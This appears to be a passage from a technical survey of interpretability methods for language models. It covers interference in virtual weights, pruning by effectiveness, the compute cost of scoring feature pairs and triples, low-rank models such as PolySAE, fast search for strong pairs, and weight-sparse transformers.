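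These figures assume the same H100 speed as the rest of the report, which a model this small would probably not reach. The effectiveness row assumes 2 FLOPs per weight per token, and the helpfulness rows assume a full run of the model for every token. Testing all the weights with full runs would take about a billion times the compute used to train the model, which matches the ratio TP/(3D). Using the exact formula for logits would save about a third of the work, and skipping tokens where the source is inactive would save more. Turner, Wu and Batson instead measured a random sample of 7,765 weights, and smaller sets for the examples they examined closely.

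### Large weights that don't matter

The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", by predicting "E". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any probability this weight adds goes to a wrong token, but it does little harm because other routes through the model lower the logit of "utions" enough to make it implausible. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations.

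This is better evidence of interference than Ameisen and colleagues had for their 18-layer model, where they found large weights between features that never fired together in a sample. Here the researchers measured the harm on the training data. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so the result doesn't depend on how well a dictionary captured the model's features.

A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful. For example, the largest weights of one feature that responds to Chinese text lead to pieces of Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moves these down the list, though some harmful weights still rank among the helpful ones.

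A third feature shows the risk of reading entries one at a time. It fires on newlines in blocks of computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The most effective inputs are tabs, spaces and similar tokens, whose negative weights stop the feature from firing on whitespace other than newlines. Attention provides the signal that the text is code.

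Turner, Wu and Batson drew a separate sample of 1,111 weights, including many of the most effective, to compare effectiveness with helpfulness across the model. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range, and only helpful ones remained at the top. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so size did not consistently separate them.

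### How many weights the model needs

Turner, Wu and Batson then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every level, and it also did worse within each family except the negative weights from features to logits.

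The remaining 15% is still 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When only 1% of the weights remained, which is roughly the original model's parameter count, the model performed much worse.

A better score would probably not shrink the model much further. In the random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, about 13% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. Many of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but tens of percent of the weights are still clearly helpful.

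Fewer weights would be needed if some loss of performance is acceptable. Keeping 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million in the whole model, would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. Keeping 13.6%, or about 45 million, would preserve 99%. The 2.43% estimate is based on about 190 weights in the sample, and finding the 8 million would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million.

Both figures also rely on the effects of separate removals adding up. Scaled to the whole model, the sample's helpful weights total about 6 nats and its harmful ones about 0.5. The difference is larger than the 4.94 nats the model gains over guessing. The excess could be sampling error, or the weights may interact.

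Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that the main obstacle is the basis, the set of units between which they calculated the weights. Suppose the model has learned that tokens that end a word tend to precede tokens that begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, expressing this rule takes a million weights between individual tokens, all of which may be helpful. A basis with one unit for each group could express it with a single connection. Turner and colleagues suspect that units for languages or parts of speech might simplify the model in this way.

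Another possible basis comes from splitting up a model's parameters instead of its activations, as Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey do in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference in the virtual weights between these components.

### What one layer leaves out

The study's percentages may not hold for large models. The model has only one MLP, so no feature feeds into another, and the 331 million weights include none of the feature-to-feature connections that make up most of a large model's table. The transcoder has 16 features per dimension of the residual stream, while the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about 4,000 if that model's activation has 8,192 numbers. Training also stopped after about 98 million tokens, when the model's loss was still falling. Longer training made the interference weights more structured in the copying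 network of Olah and colleagues, so a fully trained language model might have a different pattern.

Most large models also use normalization, which rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on everything in it. A virtual weight then has a different effect on different tokens, so a fixed table of these weights is only approximate. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the company's researchers had spent years trying to remove normalization because it makes circuits harder to analyze.

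Scores that take less compute could replace Fisher effectiveness in frontier models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that scores based on average attribution, similar to ERA, gave results close to those of effectiveness in the one-layer model, and that the company's researchers already use TWERA on larger models.

Olah and colleagues suggest checking such scores, which take less compute, by applying the exact definitions to a small number of weights in real models and comparing the results. Testing 7,765 connections on a billion tokens each would take about a quarter of the compute used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens. The sample would have to favor features that fire together, since most pairs in a large dictionary never fire together in a billion tokens.

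## Triples, and low-rank models of them

Nearly all of the compute and storage figures so far are for pairs of features. How much the work grows for triples depends on which combinations a method visits. If it scores every combination in a dictionary of n features, it goes from about n²/2 pairs to n³/6 triples, which multiplies the work by n/3, or 1.5 million for a dictionary of 4.5 million features. If it visits only combinations of the k features active on each token, the factor is about k/3, or 78 for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary.

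| Step | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-based scores, 4.5 million features, rank 4,096 | 8 × 10^16 FLOPs, 3 minutes | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, 70,000 hours |
| Table of those scores | 20 terabytes | 30 exabytes |
| Weight-based scores, 34 million features, rank 8,192 | 10^19 FLOPs, 5 hours | 10^26 FLOPs, 60 million hours |
| Table of those scores | 1.2 petabytes | 13 zettabytes |
| Co-firing counts on 1 billion tokens | 2.7 × 10^13 increments | 2.1 × 10^15 increments |
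| Text in which an average combination fires together once by chance | 16 billion tokens | 2 × 10^15 tokens |
| Ablating every active combination in 1 billion tokens | 0.9 training runs | 72 training runs |

The times are for one H100, and the tables use 2 bytes per score. The last three rows are for the Haiku dictionary, which has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Those rows are based on an assumed training run of 10 trillion tokens.

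### Scoring triples from the weights

A virtual weight joins two features, so a three-way score needs a layer that multiplies features together. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied such a layer. Each of its neurons computes the product of two inner products, (w_r · x)(v_r · x), with no further nonlinear function. If the input x is a sum of feature directions, each neuron's output is a sum over pairs of input features. The weight with which input features i and j together affect output feature k is then

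S_ijk = Σ a_ir b_jr c_kr, with the sum running over neurons r from 1 to R.

Here a_ir is the inner product of feature i's direction with w_r, b_jr is the inner product of feature j's direction with v_r, and c_kr measures how well neuron r's output matches what feature k responds to. A table with three indices, like the one this sum defines, is called a third-order tensor. Its rank is the smallest number of such products that add up to it, which here is at most R. The full score also includes the same sum with i and j swapped.

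A program can multiply a_i by b_j once for each pair and then take the inner product with every c_k, which takes 2R FLOPs per triple. At rank 4,096, the 1.5 × 10^19 triples of a 4.5-million-feature dictionary take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, about four times the 6ND estimate for training Gemma 2 2B. At rank 8,192, the triples of a 34-million-feature dictionary take nearly three times as much compute as training Llama 3.1 405B. These figures count each set of three features once. If the pair comes from one dictionary and the output from another of the same size, there are three times as many triples to score, because any feature in the second dictionary can be the output for any pair in the first.

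The comparison with Gemma only concerns size. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the model's MLPs pass one of the two factors through a nonlinear function, so no exact three-way table exists for them. Google also trained the model to match the predictions of a larger one, and the 6ND rule leaves out the compute for running that larger model. If the larger model had 7 billion parameters, like the teacher in some of Google's smaller tests, running it on the 2 trillion training tokens would have taken 2.8 × 10^22 FLOPs. Scoring all triples would then take about twice the combined compute for training Gemma and running its teacher, instead of four times the 6ND estimate.

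Writing 30 exabytes at 1 gibibyte a second would take about 900 years. As with pairs, the factors hold the same information in far less space, here three matrices of a, b and c values totaling 111 gigabytes. The average squared score can also be calculated from three small matrices, which an H100 can compute in about a second. There is again no such formula for the largest scores.

Scoring all pairs always took less compute than training the dictionary, but this isn't true of triples. If the rank R equals the activation width d, the ratio of scoring compute to training compute is n²/(36T), where T is the number of tokens used to train the dictionary. For a billion tokens, scoring takes more compute than training once the dictionary has more than about 190,000 features. For a small dictionary of 16,384 features and a rank of 2,304, an H100 could still score all 7 × 10^11 triples in about 7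 seconds, and the table of scores would fill 1.5 terabytes.

### Counting and ablating active triples

A token with 235 active features has 235 × 234 × 233/6 triples, or about 2.1 million. At a billion increments a second, counting them on a billion tokens would take 25 days, compared with 8 hours for pairs. Variation in the number of active features per token also raises the count more for triples than for pairs. If half the tokens had 135 active features and half had 335, triples would need 55% more increments than if every token had 235, and pairs would need 18% more.

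The increments could give a nonzero count to at most one in 2 million of the dictionary's 4.5 × 10^21 triples. With 4 bytes for each feature and 4 for the count, storing the nonzero counts would take at most 34 petabytes, less than a third of what Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2.

The amount of text needed is a more serious limit than disk space. If features fired independently, three average features would all fire on the same token once in 2 × 10^15 tokens, which is about 130 times as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Running the encoder on that much text would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, 13 times the compute used to train that model. Even three features each active on one token in a thousand would fire together by chance only once in a billion tokens.

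A handful of co-firings is therefore strong evidence that three features are related. If every feature had the average frequency, about 80 triples in the dictionary would fire together three times in a billion tokens by chance, and probably none would fire together four times. Common features would need more co-firings to provide the same evidence.

Ablation requires a definition of a three-way interaction. It is the change in the interaction between A and B when a third feature, C, goes from off to on:

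I(A, B, C) = I(A, B with C on) − I(A, B with C off).

This involves eight values of f, one for each on/off setting of the three features. The unmodified model and the tests of single features and pairs supply seven of them, so each triple needs only one new run, with all three features off. There are about k³/6 active triples per token, and each run takes 2N FLOPs, so the ratio to training is

T × k³ / (18D).

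Testing every triple of active features on a billion tokens, with 235 active features per token, would take as much compute as 72 training runs, compared with 0.9 for pairs. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has 10 billion parameters, that is about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, slightly more than was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Testing every triple in a 4.5-million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, on one token each, would take 2.5 million times the compute used to train the model.

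### Building triples from frequent pairs

Retailers face a similar counting problem when they want to know which products customers often buy together. *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) introduced an algorithm called Apriori that finds every frequent set without counting all possible ones. It relies on the fact that a set can't occur more often than any of its subsets, so a triple's count is never higher than that of its rarest pair. If A and B fire together on 40 tokens, A, B and C fire together on at most 40, whatever C is.

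Apriori first counts single items and drops those with counts below a chosen minimum. It then counts pairs of the remaining items and drops the infrequent pairs. To find candidate triples, it joins frequent pairs that have the same first item. Suppose the frequent pairs are AB, AC, BC and BD. Joining AB with AC gives ABC, and joining BC with BD gives BCD. Since CD is not a frequent pair, BCD can't be frequent either, and the next pass through the data counts only ABC. In Agrawal and Srikant's tests, this approach was about three times as fast as earlier algorithms on small problems and more than ten times as fast on large ones.

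For a dictionary, the saving depends on how many of the active pairs are frequent. If half the pairs were frequent, independently of one another, all three pairs would be frequent in an eighth of the triples, leaving about 270,000 triples to count on each token instead of 2.1 million.

Apriori keeps every triple that reaches the minimum count, but like any cutoff on raw counts, it drops rare ones. With a minimum of 10, it would drop a triple of average features that fire together 5 times in a billion tokens, even though that is 10 million times as often as expected by chance.

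### Effects that tests of pairs can miss

Apriori works because adding a third feature can never raise a count. Interactions don't follow this rule, since three features can have a strong joint effect even if every pair appears to have none. The table shows two ways a model's score for some behavior could depend on features A, B and C. In the first, the score depends on parity, or whether the number of active features is odd or even.

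| Features on | Score depends on parity | Score requires all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 1 | 0 |
| Any two | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

In the parity case, the average score over all settings of B and C is 0.5 whether A is on or off, so A appears to have no effect. The average over both settings of C is also 0.5 for each of the four settings of A and B, so the average interaction between A and B is zero. The same holds for every other feature and pair. A search that builds triples only from pairs with a strong average interaction would miss this triple, although its three-way interaction is 4, the highest possible for a score between 0 and 1.

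The zero comes from averaging. With C off, the interaction between A and B is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. With C on, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. ProxySPEX chooses on/off settings uniformly at random, so the two values cancel. Tests on ordinary text would mostly give −2, because C is usually off.

Pairwise tests are more likely to miss the second case in ordinary text. When the score requires all three features, the interaction between A and B is 0 with C off and 1 with C on. If A and B fire together on 1,000 tokens and C fires on only one of those, their average interaction is 0.001, so a test of all active pairs could miss the behavior. Switching the features on and off at random would reveal it, because the average interaction between A and B would then be 0.5.

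Some evidence suggests that strong interactions usually contain smaller groups that also interact strongly. Butler and colleagues listed the strongest interactions in each of 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one input at a time from each interaction, on average more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also on the list. This average includes pairs and single inputs, and a single input counts as a full match whenever the constant term is on the list, so the figure for triples alone could be lower. The inputs were words and image patches, and dictionary features may behave differently.

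A pairwise score can also detect a three-way effect if the measurement takes the third feature into account. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) tested its method on the product of three inputs, which no single input or pair is enough to predict. The method adds inputs in random order and tracks the prediction error. The error fell substantially only when the third input was added, but the method still gave all three pairs a strong score of about −0.7. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested its own pairwise scores on a dataset of eight inputs that included a three-way interaction, and counted each pair within that interaction as interacting. The scores correlated at 0.91 with the correct answers. Including the third input is easy with so few inputs, but in a large dictionary it could be any of millions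 of features.

A model may also compute a three-way rule in steps. One bilinear layer can multiply only two inputs together, so multiplying three takes at least two such layers. The dictionary might then contain an intermediate feature for "exactly one of A and B", similar to the lookup features that Ameisen and colleagues found for addition. If it does, the rule would show up as ordinary connections between pairs of features. If it doesn't, a researcher would have to examine A, B and C together.

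### Approximating a three-way table

Another approach is to approximate the whole table with fewer numbers. This is straightforward for one output feature at a time. In a bilinear layer, the effects of all input pairs on that feature form a symmetric d by d matrix Q, and its total input is

xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (q_i · x)²,

where the q_i are the eigenvectors of Q and the λ_i its eigenvalues. Keeping the terms with the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation of a given rank. In an image classifier for handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues could keep only a handful of eigenvectors and lose about 0.01% of accuracy. In a small language model, they found a circuit that flips the sentiment of the next token after "not", and low-rank approximations that correlated well with the activations of many output features.

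Computing the eigenvectors for 4.5 million output features with d = 4,096 would take about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, at roughly 10d³ FLOPs per matrix. That is 40,000 times less than scoring every triple at rank 4,096. But each eigenvector may overlap with thousands of features, so it doesn't identify which pairs of features are responsible.

Approximating the table for all output features together is harder. *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) proves that many basic problems about third-order tensors are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. A best approximation may not even exist, as *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* shows. The difficulty is visible in an identity from ordinary algebra:

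N(x + y/N)³ − Nx³ = 3x²y + 3xy²/N + y³/N².

As N grows, the two cubes on the left get arbitrarily close to 3x²y but never equal it. The approximation can therefore always be improved by making N larger, and the two terms grow without limit while nearly canceling each other. A tensor chosen at random also has a nonzero chance of having no best approximation.

### PolySAE

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, built a low-rank model of pairs and triples into a sparse autoencoder. Their motivation is that an ordinary decoder can only add features together. A feature for stars and a feature for coffee may both be active near the word "Starbucks", but the sum of their directions need not represent the company. PolySAE leaves the encoder unchanged and gives the decoder two extra terms:

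x̂ = b + Az + λ₂ B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃ Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z).

Here z lists the activations of all n features, z ⊗ z lists the product of every two activations, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z lists the product of every three. The matrix A holds the usual output directions, B holds one direction for every pair, and Γ holds one for every triple. If the learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃ are both zero, the result is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

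Written out in full, B has dn² parameters and Γ has dn³. For GPT-2 Small, with an activation of 768 numbers and a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is 2 × 10^11 for pairs and 3.4 × 10^15 for triples. Koromilas and colleagues replace the cubic term with

Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z) = Σ c_r (u_r · z)³, with the sum running over r from 1 to R₃.

Each u_r contains one number for every feature, and each c_r is an output direction. Multiplying out the cube shows that features i, j and k together contribute

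6λ₃ z_i z_j z_k Σ u_ri u_rj u_rk c_r.

This has the same form as the three-way product score, but its result is a vector and its rank is only R₃. The quadratic term works the same way, with squares and a rank of R₂. Both ranks are 64 for GPT-2 Small and 128 for Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B.

All three terms share the same u_r, which keeps the number of added parameters small. The increase is d² + d(R₂ + R₃) + 2, or 688,130 parameters for GPT-2 Small, about 3% of the 25 million in the ordinary autoencoder. The cubic term accounts for fewer than 50,000 of them. Training took 108 minutes instead of 90 and used 10% more GPU memory. Koromilas and colleagues keep the u_r at right angles to one another. The runaway approximation in the algebraic example requires two nearly parallel directions, so this constraint rules it out.

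The researchers tested the features by using one at a time to predict labels such as a text's topic, language or sentiment. Across four models and three types of sparse autoencoder, PolySAE raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 8 percentage points. The average gain shrank as the models grew, from about 12 points for GPT-2 Small to 9.5 for Pythia-410M, 8.5 for Pythia-1.4B and 3 for Gemma 2 2B, so it is uncertain how much a frontier model's dictionary would benefit.

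Although the decoder is more flexible, it did not reconstruct activations more accurately overall. Its error was higher than the ordinary autoencoder's in 7 of the 12 comparisons and lower in 3. The prediction test uses only the features' own activations, so the gain shows that training with the new decoder produced more useful features, but not how much the cubic term contributed.

The evidence about specific interactions is stronger for pairs than for triples. The learned strength of a pair barely correlated with how often its features fired together (0.06), so the quadratic term does more than repeat co-firing counts. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well each matched the combined meaning of its two features, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. For triples, Koromilas and colleagues give selected examples. In one, features for the ending "-ing", the stock market and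 investment are all active on the name Investing.com.

They found these examples by starting from pairs with a strong learned interaction but few co-firings, and keeping the highest-scoring third feature for each pair. Like other searches that start from pairs, this could miss a triple whose pairs are all weak. Starting from pairs isn't necessary for this dictionary, because an H100 could compute the strength of all 7 × 10^11 learned triples in about 12 seconds.

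PolySAE's cubic term describes the strengths of all triples with about 1.1 million numbers, or one for every 670,000 triples, so it can't give each triple an independent value. PolySAE learns a compressed summary that reconstructs activations well on average, so even a complete list of those strengths would not be a check of every triple. The interactions are also between features within one reconstructed activation, and they may not match the effects of ablating those features on the model's output.

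Training barely penalizes the summary for omitting rare triples. Suppose three features fire together once in 10 million tokens, and omitting their joint effect causes an error as large as the entire activation. This adds 10^-7 to the average normalized error, which is 0.217 for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary. In the 300 million tokens used to train the GPT-2 Small version, the triple would appear about 30 times over about 73,000 training steps. The decoder could represent it only by adjusting some of the 64 shared components, which would also change its reconstruction of more common combinations. If training leaves the triple out, its learned strength may be close to zero even if its effect in the language model is large.

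## Finding and explaining only the strongest pairs

A low-rank summary saves space by approximating every score. The other way is to store a few scores exactly and discard the rest. Keeping the 100 strongest partners of each of the 30 million features in the Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary takes 3 billion entries. Each entry needs 4 bytes to identify the partner and 2 for the score, so the total is 18 gigabytes, compared with 900 terabytes for the scores of all 4.5 × 10^14 pairs.

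Keeping a fixed number of partners differs from applying a fixed cutoff. A list of 100 includes weak connections for a feature with few strong ones, and omits most of the connections for a feature with thousands. With a cutoff, the length of the list can't be known in advance without a histogram of all the scores.

Either kind of list still requires the full scan, which takes about two hours on one H100 for this dictionary. The alternatives are to score every pair approximately or to rule out most pairs without scoring them.

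### Shortening the vectors

Random projection replaces each feature's direction with a shorter list of numbers, called a sketch, that roughly preserves inner products. For an activation of 4,096 numbers and sketches of 1,024, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,024 random vectors, each with 4,096 entries of +1 or −1.
2. Take the inner product of each random vector with every feature's direction and divide by 32, the square root of 1,024. The 1,024 results for a direction are its sketch.
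3. Use the inner product of two sketches as an estimate of the inner product of the original directions.
4. Recompute the exact score for every pair whose estimate passes the cutoff.

Each of the 1,024 positions contributes a very noisy estimate of the same inner product, and the errors mostly cancel in the sum. Pagh (2011) notes in *Compressed Matrix Multiplication* that the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sketch's length. For directions of length 1, whose inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, the typical error is about 1/32, or 0.03. A virtual weight is this cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two directions, so its error grows with those lengths.

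Suppose that nearly all of the 10^13 pairs in a 4.5-million-feature dictionary have a true cosine of zero. With a cutoff of about 0.16, five times the typical error in the estimated cosine, roughly 6 million of these pairs pass by chance. An H100 can recheck them in a ten-thousandth of a second. Real directions are seldom exactly perpendicular, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016. Including this spread raises the number of false candidates to about 80 million, which is still easy to recheck. The cutoff also misses about 0.2% of pairs with a true cosine of 0.25, and half of pairs whose true cosine is exactly at the cutoff.

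Using sketches makes the scan only four times faster, because the program still compares every pair and the sketches are a quarter as long as the directions. For this dictionary, the scan takes about 40 seconds instead of nearly 3 minutes.

### Skipping most pairs

Some methods avoid looking at every pair. In the table, n is the number of features, d is the width of the activation and ρ is the cosine of the strong pairs.

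| Method | Running time | Condition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality-sensitive hashing | n^(2/(1+ρ)) | ρ is close to 1 | Pairs that never share a bucket |
| Compressed matrix multiplication | nd + db log b, for b buckets | A few large scores dominate the sum of squares | Scores smaller than the noise in a bucket |
| Valiant's correlation search | n^1.62, later improved to n^1.58 | Nearly all other pairs are much weaker | Pairs that noise hides in every round |

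The running times leave out constant and logarithmic factors. The times for hashing and correlation search come from *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (Alman and Zhang, 2023) and apply to a test problem with one correlated pair among random vectors of +1s and −1s.

Locality-sensitive hashing sorts directions into buckets so that similar ones tend to share a bucket. A simple version draws 22 random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a direction lies on. The 22 results determine which of 4.2 million buckets the direction goes in, so an average bucket holds about one of the 4.5 million input directions. The program compares only directions in the same bucket, then repeats the process with new planes to find similar pairs that the first set separated.

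Two directions with a cosine of 0.9 share a bucket 3.3% of the time. A search of about 90 rounds has a 95% chance of finding such a pair and computes less than 0.2% of the inner products in an exact scan. Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 share a bucket once in 85,000 rounds, so the same 95% chance requires about 250,000 rounds. Those rounds use 5.6 million planes, more than there are features, so assigning the buckets alone takes more work than comparing every pair.

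Better hashing schemes reach the running time in the table, n^1.54 for a cosine of 0.3, but this approaches n² as the strong pairs get weaker. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen, 2015) calls this the curse of weak outliers. It could easily affect feature dictionaries, because a cosine of 0.3 is already 19 times the typical value for random directions, so much weaker pairs can still stand out.

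A nearest-neighbor index organizes the directions in advance, then checks only the most promising ones for each query. The index can take a lot of memory. In the original hashing design by Indyk and Motwani, which Karppa and colleagues describe, finding partners with a cosine of 0.3 when other pairs have cosines near zero takes about n^1.7 entries. For 4.5 million features, that is ten times as many entries as there are numbers in the input directions. An index can also miss true partners. A researcher can measure how often by running an exact search for 10,000 randomly chosen features, which takes less than a second on an H100, and checking which of their partners the index failed to return.

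### Adding many pairs into one bucket

Pagh's method puts pairs of features, rather than single features, into buckets. Each output direction i gets a random number h₁(i) and a random sign, and each input direction j gets a random number h₂(j) and its own random sign. The pair goes into bucket h₁(i) + h₂(j), wrapping around from the last bucket to the first. Each bucket holds the sum of its pairs' scores, each multiplied by the pair's two signs. To estimate one pair's score, the program multiplies the bucket's sum by that pair's two signs. The other scores in the bucket add noise that averages to zero.

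The program can fill the buckets without going through the pairs one by one. Every score is a sum over d dimensions, and within one dimension the bucket totals are the coefficients of a product of two polynomials. The fast Fourier transform computes this product in about b log b steps. To identify the largest scores, the program then makes further sketches of selected rows and columns. An error-correcting code determines which rows and columns are selected, so the program can read the row and column of a strong pair from the pattern of large and small totals.

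In *Engineering Compressed Matrix Multiplication with the Fast Walsh-Hadamard Transform*, Andersson and Karppa (2026) made the method up to four times faster by using a simpler transform. On 64-core machines, it was up to 40 times faster than Intel's standard multiplication routine when a few entries dominated the product. It was only narrowly faster in a harder test with one strong pair in a table full of small scores. It nearly always found that pair, but its estimate of the pair's score was within 0.1 of the true value only about 60% of the time.

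A feature dictionary is less favorable than either test. Andersson and Karppa used square matrices, so each vector had as many entries as there were vectors, which made chance correlations tiny. The 4.5 million features have only 4,096 entries each. If unrelated features point in random directions, the squared cosines of all 10^13 pairs add up to about 2.4 billion. Dividing this sum by the number of buckets and taking the square root gives the typical error, so an error of 0.03 requires 2.5 trillion buckets, a quarter of the number of pairs. Filling them takes about ten times as many operations as the exact scan, even with the faster transform.

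Buckets could be more useful for co-firing counts, where storage is the main problem. The billion-token count for the Haiku dictionary involves 2.7 × 10^13 increments. A program could multiply each increment by its pair's random sign and add it to one of a billion 4-byte buckets. The buckets would take up 4 gigabytes instead of up to 330 terabytes, and the typical error in a pair's estimated count would be at least 160. A pair of average features that always fire together has a count of about 7,800, so it would stand out on a second pass through the text. A count of 10 would be too small to distinguish from the error. Very common pairs would add to the error unless the program counted them separately.

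### Comparing blocks of features

Gregory Valiant's algorithm begins by widening the gap between strong and weak pairs. It replaces each vector with products of several of its entries, which raises every inner product to a power. With products of three entries, cosines of 0.3 and 0.03 become 0.027 and 0.000027, so the ratio between them grows from 10 to 1,000. There are an enormous number of possible products, so the algorithm uses a random sample.

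The program then adds the vectors together in blocks, with random signs, and compares all the blocks in one matrix multiplication. An unusually large result indicates that two blocks contain a strong pair, and the program finds it by comparing each vector in one block with each vector in the other. Karppa and colleagues sped this up by sampling the products so that the program can expand and add the vectors in a single multiplication.

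The main obstacle is the required gap between strong correlations and the background level. *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* (2024) gives a version of Valiant's theorem in which the strong correlations must be more than 12 times the background level. Each pair above that level also adds about n^0.62 steps to the running time. Finding cosines of 0.3 requires a background level below 0.025, but about 11% of random pairs in 4,096 dimensions exceed 0.025. Those pairs alone would take over a thousand times as many steps as there are pairs in total.

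The bounds of Karppa and colleagues allow a narrower gap. If the strong cosines are 0.3 and the background is at most 0.1, one of these bounds is about n^1.88 after the program rounds the directions to +1s and −1s. For 4.5 million features, that is a sixth of n², before the omitted factors. This bound relies on matrix multiplication methods too complicated to be practical. With Strassen's simpler method, the exponent is 1.87 even if the background is negligible, and Alman and Zhang lower it to 1.80 by using an operation that takes less computation but only approximates matrix multiplication.

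For a few million features, the exact scan is hard to beat. For a billion features, it takes about 2,300 H100 hours when an activation has 4,096 numbers. Hashing could help at that size, but only if the pairs of interest have high cosines.

### What falls below the cutoff

Finding large scores is useful only if they are the important ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues based WeightLens on the assumption that a connection is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. In support, they report that many of the strongest connections in the weights also appear in attribution graphs for inputs relevant to the feature. The comparison was qualitative, and they found that such connections don't always hold across contexts. In the one-layer transformer, size did not reliably separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

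A cutoff also removes many small effects. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected cross-layer transcoders*, points out that features usually depend slightly on a long tail of earlier features, whose contributions can add up to a large total. If 200 active features each add 0.01 to a target's input, together they add 2, twice as much as a single connection that adds 1. But a cutoff might keep the single connection and drop all 200.

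Some strong connections may exist only in one particular dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders of several widths on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and looked for features that recurred in a second training run. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred. With a million features, only 22,000 (about 2%) recurred, and they accounted for 14% of activations. If features recurred at this 2% rate in dictionaries at two layers, about one connection in 2,000 would join two recurring features. Many of the recurring features closely match single neurons in the model's MLP. The others poorly matched how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

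A dictionary may also describe connections that the language model doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that cross-layer transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single-step connections. The output stays the same, but a list of the strongest pairs would describe the wrong mechanism.

### Training models to have fewer connections

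Developers can train a model to have few connections instead of discarding weak ones after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models they compared had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, few enough to store and test one by one.

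To check whether the models were easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping the loss below a target. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher might find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

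Sparsity makes a model of a given size less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, but those results are preliminary.

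Small circuits can also be misleading. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced most of the size advantage on simple English sentences, then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name. Pruning still produced a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 units, compared with about 10 in the circuit for choosing the correct pronoun.

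In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences. Some units changed meaning after pruning. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

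The same idea can apply to a dictionary. Drori (2025) trained transcoders together with an on/off switch for every virtual weight, and penalized the number of switches that were on. Attention patterns still came from the original model, Pythia-70m, which has six layers. Reconstruction improved with more connections per feature, and at about 100 per feature, many features and connections seemed to make sense. But many features died during training, as they did in ordinary transcoders trained the same way. Drori doubted that the results gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of a standard dictionary, and expected clear benefits only below about 20 connections per feature.

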